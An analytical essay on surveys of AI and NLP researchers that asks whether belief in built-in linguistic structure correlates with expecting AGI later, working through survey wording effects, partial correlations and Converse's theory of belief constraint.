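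*Introducing LEAP*, an online forum post, describes an earlier survey of the panel. The average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks, and 28% to a slow scenario, in which AI is useful but not transformative. One commenter argues that the post misreports these figures. The scenarios describe what AI would be able to do, and any of the disputed approaches could lead to them. Since the panel also includes economists, many members may have no firm opinion on whether a learning system needs built-in grammar or symbolic rules.

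### A poll that asked about a breakthrough and a date

A small online survey from October 2026 did ask 103 AI researchers about both the route to AGI and when it will arrive. The publication Cybernews ran it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for.

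Of the 103 respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Another 3.9% thought it impossible. 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said that current methods are sufficient, and 26.2% said that they might be.

Playtech doesn't report how the two sets of answers overlap, but the totals imply a minimum. The percentages correspond to 68 people who thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 who thought it needed a breakthrough. Only 49 people did not say a breakthrough was needed, so even if all of them were among the 68, the other 19 must have held both views. So at least 19 of the 54 people who thought a breakthrough was needed, or 35%, thought AGI was at most five years away.

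This shows that many of these respondents think AGI needs something new but still expect it soon. It doesn't show whether the two opinions are linked. If they were unrelated, about 36 of the 54 would have held both views. If only 19 did, then all 49 of the others expected AGI within five years, and the link would be strong, with people who think AGI needs something new tending to expect it later, as is usually assumed. The poll is also a weak measure of belief in built-in structure, since the breakthrough could be a new learning algorithm that needs no help from experts.

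### Who gave earlier dates

In the AI Impacts surveys, Grace and colleagues found that forecasts differed by the region where respondents took their first degree. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. In all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, those who had studied in Asia expected it significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America.

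Grace and colleagues found no significant difference in predicted dates by seniority, whether they divided respondents into four groups by time in the field or by number of citations. These comparisons covered only 208 and 229 people, so they could have missed a small effect. In a random sample of respondents, the researchers also looked at gender, the year people started their PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia. Most of these had no significant association with the date either.

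The survey compared respondents by where they had published, but not by school of thought. People who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and people who had published only at the other four venues gave dates about three months apart for high-level machine intelligence and about six years apart for full automation of labour. The AAAI conference also covers symbolic methods, so its authors might be expected to give later dates, but the comparison groups them with authors from ICLR, a conference centred on deep learning.

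Some groups were less likely to respond, including people working in industry, who were only 61% as common among respondents as among those who didn't answer. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. Their staff may plausibly be unusually confident in scaling and unusually likely to expect AGI soon. If so, including too few of them would make any link between the two opinions look weaker than it is in the field as a whole.

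### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two questions about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of its arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the combined answers reached a 50% chance after 17 years (2040) for the first group and 34 years (2057) for the second. Because the assignment was random, the wording must have caused nearly all of this difference.

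The forecasts depended even more on which milestone the survey asked about. In 2023, respondents expected full automation of labour 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence, and in 2024 the gap was still 56 years. This gap is hard to justify, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. They note that only the question about high-level machine intelligence included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about full automation came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded people how hard some jobs are to automate.

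*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a long delay, but it contradicts the instruction to respondents to think about feasibility. Some respondents may have made the same mistake.

Here are the differences in 2023, for high-level machine intelligence except in the first row:

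| Comparison | Difference in the year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every occupation instead of every task | 69 years |
| Fixed years instead of fixed probabilities | 17 years |
| Survey in 2023 instead of 2022 | 13 years |
| First degree outside Asia instead of in Asia | 11 years |
| NeurIPS or ICML instead of the other venues | about 3 months |

### How large an effect of views on structure could be

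Sarma and colleagues identify scaling, architecture and the limits of current approaches as one of the main disputes behind differing AGI timelines. They also note that people with the same definition and information still often disagree. It is therefore reasonable to look for a link between researchers' views on inductive bias and when they expect AGI. A rough calculation shows how many years' difference those views might make.

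In Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 survey, the middle half of the answers put human-level AI between 29 and 69 years away. Suppose that today's dates vary by the same proportion, around AI Impacts' 2023 figure of 24 years, and that half of the respondents think AGI needs designed structure. The gap between the two halves then depends on the correlation between this opinion and the date:

| Correlation | Middle date, structure needed | Middle date, everyone else | Gap |
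|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 2049 | 2045 | about 3 years |
| 0.20 | 2050 | 2044 | about 6 years |
| 0.28 | 2052 | 2043 | about 9 years |

The calculation assumes that the logarithms of the waiting times follow a bell curve. The last row uses 0.28, the metasurvey's upper limit for the correlation between views on structure and views on progress toward AGI. The correlation with dates could be higher. If 0.28 is about right, opinions on structure would shift dates by a little less than studying in Asia does, and by about half as much as the choice between asking about fixed years and asking about fixed probabilities.

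Differences in question wording make comparisons between surveys almost useless for finding a link between believing AI needs built-in structure and expecting AGI later. Suppose one survey asked symbolic AI researchers for the chance of AGI within fixed periods, and another asked deep learning researchers for the year in which the chance reaches 50%. The first group could appear to expect AGI 17 years later even if both groups had identical opinions. The same effect would hide a real nine-year gap in the opposite direction.

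The problem is much smaller within a single survey, because the analyst knows which question each person answered and can compare people who answered the same one. Even pooling answers to different questions would have a limited effect. On the assumptions above, mixing the two ways of asking would reduce a correlation of 0.28 to about 0.25, and also mixing answers about tasks and occupations would reduce it to about 0.19.

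Region might be related to both opinions. If 30% of the people who think structure is necessary had studied in Asia, compared with 50% of everyone else, the 11-year regional gap alone would make the first group's forecasts about two years later. That is most of the gap expected from a correlation of 0.11. The metasurvey had too few respondents from Asia to help rule this out, whereas about 39% of those in the 2023 AI Impacts survey's regional comparison had studied there.

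The AI Impacts survey had enough respondents to detect a weak link. With 1,714 dates, a correlation of about 0.05 would be statistically significant, and with only the 837 people who received fixed years, the threshold would be about 0.07. If AI Impacts had also given all of these people the metasurvey's statement on expert-designed inductive biases, reworded to refer to AGI, it could have detected a far weaker link than the surveys of 2009 to 2013 could.

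## Two surveys of 2025 on researchers' fields and their views of AI

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people and found a correlation of −0.31 between thinking that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI and thinking that AGI is too far away to worry about. None of the surveys described so far came with a published correlation between views on how to reach AGI and views on how far away it is. The negative sign fits the common assumption, but neither statement mentions built-in structure or a date. Højer and colleagues (2025) compared researchers from different fields. A respondent's field was related to whether they called current language models intelligent, but not significantly related to whether they expected future ones to be.

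### The nine statements

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most invitees had written papers for NeurIPS, and about 100 were PhD students. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Of the respondents who stated their occupation, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. These percentages are possible only if 86 people answered that question, and the results for the nine statements are consistent with 83 people answering, so about a quarter of the 111 apparently skipped these questions or dropped out.

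The survey defined AGI as AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists" (STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics). This is a higher standard than human-level AI, so a respondent could expect AI to match ordinary people soon but expect AGI only in the distant future.

To write the statements, Field had the language model Claude extract the main objections to AI safety concerns from 42 interviews with AI researchers, and then reworded the nine most common. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last column shows how the ratings correlate with those for the first statement:

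| Statement (some shortened) | Agreed | Correlation with "too far away" |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | – |
| Some AIs may be moral patients, whose welfare we should care about | 57% | −0.01 |
| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | −0.31 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | +0.22 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | +0.33 |
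| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | +0.23 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | −0.29 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | +0.30 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | −0.24 |

With 83 respondents, a correlation has to be at least about 0.22 in either direction to be significant, so every correlation in the table is significant except the one for moral patients.

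### What "too far away" measures

Someone who agrees with the first statement believes both that AGI is a long way off and that the distance removes the reason to worry. As with the metasurvey's statement that AGI should be a priority, the responses don't show whether people who are worried expect AGI early or late.

Ratings of the first statement correlated about as strongly with the view that risks are overstated (+0.33) as with views on existing methods (−0.31), so they seem to reflect attitudes to risk at least as much as beliefs about the route to AGI. Some respondents may have agreed with any statement that seemed to dismiss the worry.

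The correlation of −0.31 explains about 10% of the variance. The best-fitting line through the ratings gives an average of about 2.5 on the "too far away" scale for people who agree that existing methods can produce AGI, and about 3.2 for people who disagree. These averages are on opposite sides of the neutral point, 3, but both are close to it. If the 83 people were a random sample, the true correlation could be between about −0.10 and −0.49.

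The result also narrowly misses statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Field plotted the first statement against twelve other answers, and the Bonferroni correction for that many comparisons lowers the threshold for the p-value (the chance of a correlation at least this strong if there were no link) from 0.05 to 0.0042. The p-value here was 0.0043. A reader who came to the data to test only this pair wouldn't need the correction, though.

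The figure of −0.31 is slightly beyond the metasurvey's limit of 0.28 for the link between structure and progress toward AGI, but the two figures concern different pairs of opinions. The statement about existing methods also covers only part of what the common assumption is about. People who reject that statement may disagree about what is missing, like the AAAI respondents who doubted scaling. In free-text answers, one respondent wrote that neural techniques could never produce AGI and another that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all", but neither wrote what would.

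Respondents who doubted existing methods often did not believe that AGI was remote. Of the 83 respondents, 48 did not agree that AGI was too far away to worry about, and only 22 agreed that existing methods can produce it. So at least 26 of the 48 either did not think existing methods would be enough or were not sure.

People who knew more about Markov random fields were more likely to call AGI too far away (+0.28). A Markov random field is a statistical model in which a graph specifies which variables directly influence each other, and in many applications a person draws the graph. Knowledge of these models is the questionnaire's closest measure of experience with expert-designed structure. But Field chose the term to test technical knowledge, as the most specialised of four machine learning concepts, so the correlation may only reflect a long technical education. People can also know about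 a method without thinking AGI needs it.

### Groups of experts, and the timelines they prefer

Field compares average ratings by occupation. The averages fit groups of about 7 safety researchers, 55 academics and 14 people in industry:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
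| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers differ clearly from academics and industry researchers on all three, while those two groups differ little from each other. This fits the idea that a researcher's community shapes expectations about AGI. But the contrast is based on seven people, most of them from one programme, and people presumably go into safety work partly because they already think AGI may come soon.

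A rough calculation from the averages suggests that a few safety researchers who are confident in existing methods and worried about AGI don't produce much of the −0.31 correlation. Differences between occupational groups account for about 0.09 of it, and the correlation among people with the same kind of job is still about −0.25.

Field puts most emphasis on groups of opinions rather than groups of people, taken from a network that connects opinions with correlations of 0.25 or more. In the "AI as a controllable tool" worldview, AIs have no goals of their own, people can switch them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" worldview, advanced AIs develop a drive to preserve themselves, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. The statement about existing methods belongs to neither. The two worldviews separate researchers by what they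 think AI will be like, and provide little information about how they think people will build it.

The survey's question about timelines is easy to misread. It asked, "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" The four options were never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. This measures the timeline respondents prefer. A researcher who expects AGI within five years and dreads it could choose "never", and one who expects it in 2100 could want it as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", though on average they disagreed most strongly that AGI is too far away to worry about. Of the people in industry, 36%, or five of 14, preferred rapid development. (The paper prints "36" without a percent sign, but the sample contained too few industry researchers for it to be a head count.)

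In Field's survey, all three tool opinions correlated with calling AGI too far away, which suggests that people with the tool worldview expect AGI later. Field also lists a "preference for shorter AGI timelines" as a feature of that worldview, which someone skimming the paper could mistake for an expectation that AGI will come sooner. Preferred timelines had almost no correlation with calling AGI too far away (0.09, with a p-value of 0.42), so they can't stand in for expected timelines.

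### What researchers in different fields mean by intelligence

Højer and colleagues asked researchers what they mean by "intelligence" and whether language models have it. They advertised the survey on Bluesky, LinkedIn and seven mailing lists, including ones for computational linguists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers. Of the 303 people who finished the survey, 240 worked in academia and 59 in industry, and most were based in north-western Europe or North America. Another 86 people started but didn't finish, many of them leaving after the background questions.

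To draw up its criteria for intelligence, the team started from a published collection of 72 definitions and looked for recurring ideas. Respondents ticked every criterion relevant to their own use of the word, and then every one that current systems lacked:

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
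| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Language understanding, creativity and consciousness had no definition, so the team analysed these three criteria separately. Only 36% said current systems lacked language understanding. Højer and colleagues see a change since 2022, when the metasurvey's respondents split evenly on whether a text-only model could understand language, but the comparison is loose because the two questions differed.

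All of these criteria describe what a system can do, not how it gained the ability. The questionnaire defined reasoning as logical inference, which a system could carry out with a hand-built solver or with a network trained on text. A nativist and an empiricist could therefore choose the same criteria, and apparently many did. The team found no significant differences between research areas in the choice of criteria, although such differences would be expected if scientific traditions had given fields different ideas of intelligence. The few differences it did find were between career stages. Postdocs, for example, were less likely to choose embodiment.

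### How field and research goals relate to the ratings

Only 3% of respondents strongly agreed that current systems based on large language models are intelligent, while 31% strongly disagreed. When respondents judged animals and machines one by one, they called these systems intelligent less often than ants but more often than amoebas.

The next question was whether future systems "based on similar technology" would be intelligent, and 40% agreed or strongly agreed, compared with 29% for current systems. This is similar to asking whether existing methods will be enough, but the question sets no deadline. Respondents also applied their own definitions of intelligence, which may require less than AGI.

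Respondents' ratings of current systems differed significantly by research area. About 14% of computational linguists called the systems intelligent, compared with about 27% of those who gave AI as their area and about 45% of cognitive scientists. The low figure for computational linguists fits the idea that a tradition of explicit linguistic structure makes researchers sceptical of language models. The figure for cognitive scientists fits it less well, since nativism has a long history in their field too. Some groups were very small. Human–computer interaction, the only area where a majority called current systems intelligent, had just eight respondents.

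The team measured the link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relation between two sets of categories) to 1 (one determines the other). For research area, V was 0.27. That overstates the link, because small groups differ by chance. With a dozen or so areas and four possible answers, a sample of 300 would give a V of about 0.2 even if area made no difference. A standard correction lowers the 0.27 to roughly 0.17.

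Højer and colleagues found no significant differences between research areas, or between any other demographic groups, on the question about future systems. That question is closer to expectations, so the result is some evidence against the idea that a field's tradition shapes them. The evidence is limited because, with so many areas, V had to reach about 0.25 to be significant, and the survey could easily have missed a moderate link.

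Ratings of current systems also varied with career stage. About 77% of senior researchers rejected the claim that current systems are intelligent, whereas 56% of students and 48% of postdocs accepted it. Senior researchers may have trained when systems with hand-built structure were more common, or they may be more cautious about the word "intelligent", but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, seniority was not significantly related to when researchers expected human-level AI.

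Respondents' research goals were related to their answers to both questions. The 16.2% who named creating intelligent technology as a goal were more likely to consider current systems intelligent (V = 0.21) and to expect future ones to be intelligent (0.22). People who study or criticise the effects of technology on society were more likely to strongly disagree in both cases (0.25 and 0.19). Chance inflates these figures much less than the figures for research area, since each compares only two groups. After correction, the goal of building intelligent technology is about as strongly related to ratings of current systems as research area is.

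A researcher's goal doesn't show which side they take in the debate over built-in structure. Someone who wants to build intelligent machines might use symbolic rules or scale up a network, and the list of goals did not distinguish between the two. Researchers working in "AI" did not necessarily have this goal, and they were among the most sceptical about current systems.

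## What a link between the two opinions could mean

Suppose the metasurvey's unpublished correlation between thinking that linguistic structure is necessary (Q2-2) and seeing recent work as a step toward AGI (Q3-2) were −0.28, the strongest negative value the printed results allow. Respondents who think structure is necessary would then be less likely to see progress toward AGI, as people commonly assume. But the correlation wouldn't show that either opinion leads to the other. It would be at most half as strong among respondents who share a view on whether language models can understand language, and some of it could come from respondents using their answers to show which camp they belong to.

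### Four ways to get the same number

Belief in structure may come first. Someone who thinks that language technology needs explicit syntax or word senses has a reason to doubt that networks without them are on the way to AGI, since a general intelligence has to handle language. The timing also fits, because according to Michael and colleagues, about 40% of respondents published their first NLP work before 2015, so many had formed a view on grammar years before GPT-3. The word "some" in Q2-2 again weakens this explanation, because a few problems that need syntax trees are little reason to doubt that large models lead toward AGI.

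A researcher's view of AGI may also influence their view of built-in structure. GPT-3 wrote fluent, grammatical text without a built-in parser. A researcher who came to see such models as progress toward general intelligence might have concluded from their success that linguistic structure was unnecessary. Sutton reasons similarly in *The Bitter Lesson*. This direction of influence is most plausible for the roughly 30% of respondents whose first NLP work appeared in 2018 or later, when large pretrained models were already arriving.

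A general attitude to language models could produce both opinions. Of the statements in the printed list, the one about text-only models understanding language (Q4-1) correlates most strongly with both views on structure (−0.38) and views on AGI (+0.42). Someone impressed by these models may say that they could understand language, can do without grammar, and lead toward AGI, all because of that general impression. If so, persuading that person that NLP needs syntax would not change their view of AGI.

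Finally, respondents may be signaling which side they are on. Michael and colleagues think it best to read the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". In 2022, respondents guessed that nearly half of their colleagues expected scaling to solve every important problem. Agreeing that structure is necessary was therefore a way to object to what seemed to be the prevailing view, and doubting progress toward AGI could serve the same purpose. Michael and colleagues also note that the people who would attack an opinion may not be the ones who would defend its negation, as one would expect if respondents also use their answers to take sides.

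In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) describes how such camps can form without much reasoning by their members. He argues that a few people work out how a set of ideas fits together and that others receive the set as a package, learning "what goes with what" but often not why. For example, he says most Americans had picked up the notion that communists were atheists, but he would be surprised if more than a quarter had tried to explain the connection. A researcher could learn in the same way that critics of scaling also doubt talk of AGI.

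If respondents pick up the two opinions together, the link should be stronger among those who follow the public debate. Michael's team could compare the 248 respondents who used Twitter to follow NLP with the 69 who rarely or never did. But the second group is so small that the two correlations would have to differ by about 0.27 for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

### Holding views on understanding constant

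A partial correlation shows how much of a link remains among people who agree on some third question. To calculate it, an analyst predicts each person's rank on structure from their answer about understanding, does the same for their rank on AGI, and correlates what the two predictions missed. With S for structure, A for progress toward AGI and U for understanding, the formula is

partial correlation = (r_SA − r_SU × r_AU) / √((1 − r_SU²) × (1 − r_AU²)).

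At the limit of −0.28, this gives

(−0.28 − (−0.38 × 0.42)) / √((1 − 0.144) × (1 − 0.176)) = (−0.28 + 0.16) / 0.84 = −0.14.

In percentages, the gap between supporters of structure and everyone else in seeing progress toward AGI would shrink from about 28 points to about 14. Even in a random sample of 327, a partial correlation of −0.14 would be compatible with anything from about −0.25 to −0.04 in the whole field. The true correlation may also be weaker than −0.28, which changes the result a good deal:

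| Correlation between structure and AGI | The same, holding views on understanding constant |
|---|---|
| −0.28 | −0.14 |
| −0.20 | −0.05 |
| −0.16 | 0.00 |
| −0.11 | +0.06 |
| 0 | +0.19 |

If the correlation is weaker than −0.16, supporters of built-in structure are *more* likely to see progress toward AGI than other people with the same view on understanding.

The calculation can't show whether views on understanding are the common cause of the other two opinions or an intermediate step between them, because it would give the same result in both cases. A linguist might first decide that language needs syntax trees, infer that a text-only model can't understand language, and conclude from this that such models don't lead to AGI. A philosopher might start from the conviction that text alone can't convey meaning, and conclude both that NLP needs linguistic structure and that large models aren't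 a step toward AGI. If all respondents reasoned like the linguist, or all like the philosopher, the correlation between views on structure and AGI would be −0.38 × 0.42, or −0.16, and would vanish once the analyst held views on understanding constant. A correlation is the same in both directions, so a formula built only from correlations can't show which opinion came first.

The linguist's belief in structure shapes their view of understanding, which leads them to doubt AGI. A good argument against syntax trees might therefore change the linguist's mind about AGI, but it wouldn't change the philosopher's.

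Controlling for views on understanding can even create a misleading link between the two opinions. Suppose opinions on structure and on AGI are unrelated, but both influence what people think about understanding. If someone thinks linguistic structure is necessary but still agrees that a text-only model could understand language, something must have outweighed their doubts, and enthusiasm for progress toward AGI is a likely candidate. Among people who agree on understanding, the two opinions would then appear positively linked, as in the last row of the table, although neither affects the other.

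Finding out which opinion influences the other requires following the same people over time. When news upsets two opinions that a person used to hold together, the person has to change one, and Converse calls the one they keep more "central". ChatGPT's release was news of this kind for anyone who had thought both that language technology needs syntax and that large models lead nowhere. Michael and colleagues let respondents leave an email address for follow-up. Surveying those people again would show whether their views on structure in 2022 predict later changes in their views on AGI, or the reverse.

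### Gender, country and subfield

Personal background could also influence both opinions. Women were more likely than men to think linguistic structure is necessary (a correlation of +0.19). They also agreed more often that NLP needs expert-designed biases (62% against 49%), though that difference was not statistically significant. If women were also less likely to see progress toward AGI, gender would push the correlation between the two opinions in the negative direction.

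Gender can explain only a small part of the link. Michael and colleagues list the ten strongest correlations between a personal characteristic and an answer, and the weakest of these is 0.19. The correlation between gender and seeing progress toward AGI isn't on the list, so it is at most about 0.19. Gender's contribution to the link is the product of its correlations with the two opinions, which is at most 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.04. Holding gender constant would therefore move the correlation between the opinions from −0.28 to −0.25 at most. The same limit applies to every other single characteristic they analyzed, such as working in industry or being a student, although several of them together could account for more.

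Country makes even less difference if it works through views on understanding. The correlation between living in the United States and thinking that a text-only model could understand language was +0.22. Multiplying this by the correlations of understanding with the other two opinions gives about −0.08 for structure and +0.09 for AGI. The product of those two numbers is less than 0.01 in size, so even the wide gap between American and European respondents on understanding would have almost no effect on the correlation between structure and AGI.

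A researcher's subfield is a more promising explanation for a link between the two opinions. Of the respondents, 17% had recently worked on linguistic theories and cognitive modelling and 12% on syntax. These people know the most about linguistic structure, and their careers depend partly on its being useful. Converse describes opinions that go together because people in the same position share interests and information. He compares this to a spurious correlation, in which two things are linked only through a third. People then develop arguments for why the opinions belong together. The metasurvey collected data on subfields, but the published grid of correlations with personal characteristics doesn't include them.

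### Why the real link could be stronger

Respondents answered the metasurvey quickly and without a definition of AGI, so a single answer is a noisy measure of an opinion. If they had answered the same questions a week later, some would have given different answers without having changed their minds. Random noise of this kind pulls correlations towards zero.

Statisticians correct for it using the reliability of each question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects people's actual opinions and not chance. The corrected correlation is the measured one divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The metasurvey asked each question once, so nobody can calculate its reliability. If one assumes a value of 0.6 for each question, a measured correlation of 0.28 becomes

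0.28 / √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.47.

With a reliability of 0.8, the size of the correlation becomes 0.35, and with 0.5 it becomes 0.56. If both opinions are treated as yes-or-no answers, a correlation of −0.47 would mean the field is sharply divided, with about 34% of researchers who think linguistic structure is necessary seeing progress toward AGI, compared with about 80% of the rest.

But the correction multiplies the measured correlation and its sampling error by the same factor. A correlation of zero stays at zero, and −0.10 becomes only −0.17.

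The correction also changes the partial correlation. The two correlations with views on understanding strengthen too, from −0.38 to −0.63 and from +0.42 to +0.70. With all three corrected, the link between structure and AGI that remains after holding understanding constant is only about −0.04. Some of the earlier −0.14 would therefore arise because one hurried answer captures a person's view of understanding imperfectly, so holding the answer constant doesn't fully hold the view constant. On these assumptions, opinions on structure and AGI would be quite strongly linked, and opinions on language models would account for nearly all of the link.

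### What could exaggerate or hide it

Noise that affects two answers in the same way doesn't cancel out. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and the metasurvey had no reversed statements to balance this. The team considered showing each respondent either a statement or its negation at random, but decided this would complicate the analysis.

A habit of agreeing with statements raises every correlation between answers, so it makes positive links look stronger and negative links look weaker. If it accounted for 5% of the variation in each answer, a correlation that would otherwise be −0.28 would come out at about −0.22, and one of +0.28 at about +0.32. Researchers testing the common assumption could therefore overstate the link by pairing the AGI statement with the claim that scaling will be sufficient (Q2-1), since people who hold the expected combination of views agree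 with both. Pairing it with the claim that linguistic structure is necessary would understate the same link.

The order of the questions may also matter. In the team's numbering, the statements about AGI come directly after those about scale and structure. If respondents saw them in that order, they had just guessed how many colleagues sided with scaling and how many with structure, which probably brought the two camps to mind. Converse reports an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students. When the students answered it again a week later, their answers were more consistent, though nobody had pointed out the connections. Apparently, being asked about related matters was enough to make them bring their opinions into line. This is only suggestive for the metasurvey, since its respondents answered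 once and the link between structure and AGI is much looser than a logical argument.

Self-selection could exaggerate the link too. People who volunteer for a survey about controversies probably care more about them than their colleagues do, and may hold more extreme or better organized opinions. Converse estimated that the most politically sophisticated 6% of the American electorate made up more than 15% of the audience at a typical political rally, while the least sophisticated 21% made up 1%. Anyone judging the public from a rally would overestimate how well voters' opinions fit together.

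How much selection strengthens the link depends on how unusual the respondents were. If their opinions on structure were spread 30% more widely than the whole field's, a correlation of 0.20 in the field would show up as about 0.26 in the survey. Selection can also weaken a link, for instance if the most committed believers in scaling were too busy at AI companies to reply. Reweighting the answers by country or seniority wouldn't remove either effect, because respondents may differ in their opinions from non-respondents with the same background.

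### What counts as a strong link

Converse's study also offers a yardstick. He used the word "constraint" for how well one can predict a person's other opinions from one of them, and compared two groups in the United States in 1958, candidates for Congress and a sample of the general public. Both answered questions on domestic policy, such as federal housing, and on foreign policy, such as economic aid to other countries. The table gives the average strength of the links, ignoring their direction:

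| Opinions compared | Candidates | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Converse used a coefficient that leaves out tied pairs, so it tends to be higher than a Spearman correlation. For questions with four evenly used answers, a Spearman correlation of 0.28 is about 0.31 on his scale. If the correlation between opinions on structure and AGI is at its upper limit of 0.28, it is a little stronger than the average link between a candidate's domestic and foreign positions, and much stronger than most links among ordinary voters. Converse took the drop from 0.53 to 0.25 as a sign of a boundary between two fairly independent sets of beliefs. By that standard, NLP researchers' opinions on structure and AGI would also belong to two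 fairly independent sets, which would be even more separate if the correlation is below its limit.

In 2022, however, NLP researchers' views on whether language models can understand language were linked to their views on both structure and AGI. The published correlations come to a little over 0.4 on Converse's scale, slightly more than the average between a candidate's party and their position on an issue. So a researcher's opinion on understanding predicted their opinions on structure and AGI about as well as a candidate's party predicted their position on an issue.

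Economists are probably a better comparison for scientists than candidates for office. Van Gunten (2023), in *Mapping economists' belief spaces using survey data*, found that economists' views on an important set of policy questions line up ideologically, even though economists agree on these questions fairly often. Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023), in *Are Economists Overconfident?*, describe the divide as one between commitment to free markets and commitment to state intervention. A profession can therefore agree on many questions and still divide along a single line on the rest, so the 83% of NLP researchers who rejected the claim about scaling could still contain well-defined camps. Van Gunten found no second line separating Keynesians from their opponents on how to stabilize the economy, although that dispute is famous. The famous dispute between nativists and empiricists may likewise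 have little to do with how most researchers' views divide.

Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016) found that economists who are close to each other in the professional network tend to be close in ideology. They tentatively suggest that like-minded people choose each other as co-authors and may then reinforce each other's beliefs. If NLP researchers do the same, views on structure and AGI could be correlated across research groups without any individual having reasoned from one to the other. The metasurvey's 327 responses would also be weaker evidence than 327 independent opinions, because the team recruited partly through its own contacts.

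Converse's warning about direction also applies here. In the 1950s, candidates who favoured federal aid to education usually also favoured an active role for the United States abroad. Anyone who expected the same of ordinary voters would have been more wrong than someone who expected no connection. The idea that believers in built-in structure expect AGI later may come from a few prominent debaters, and the thousands of researchers who rarely join the debate may not combine their opinions the same way.
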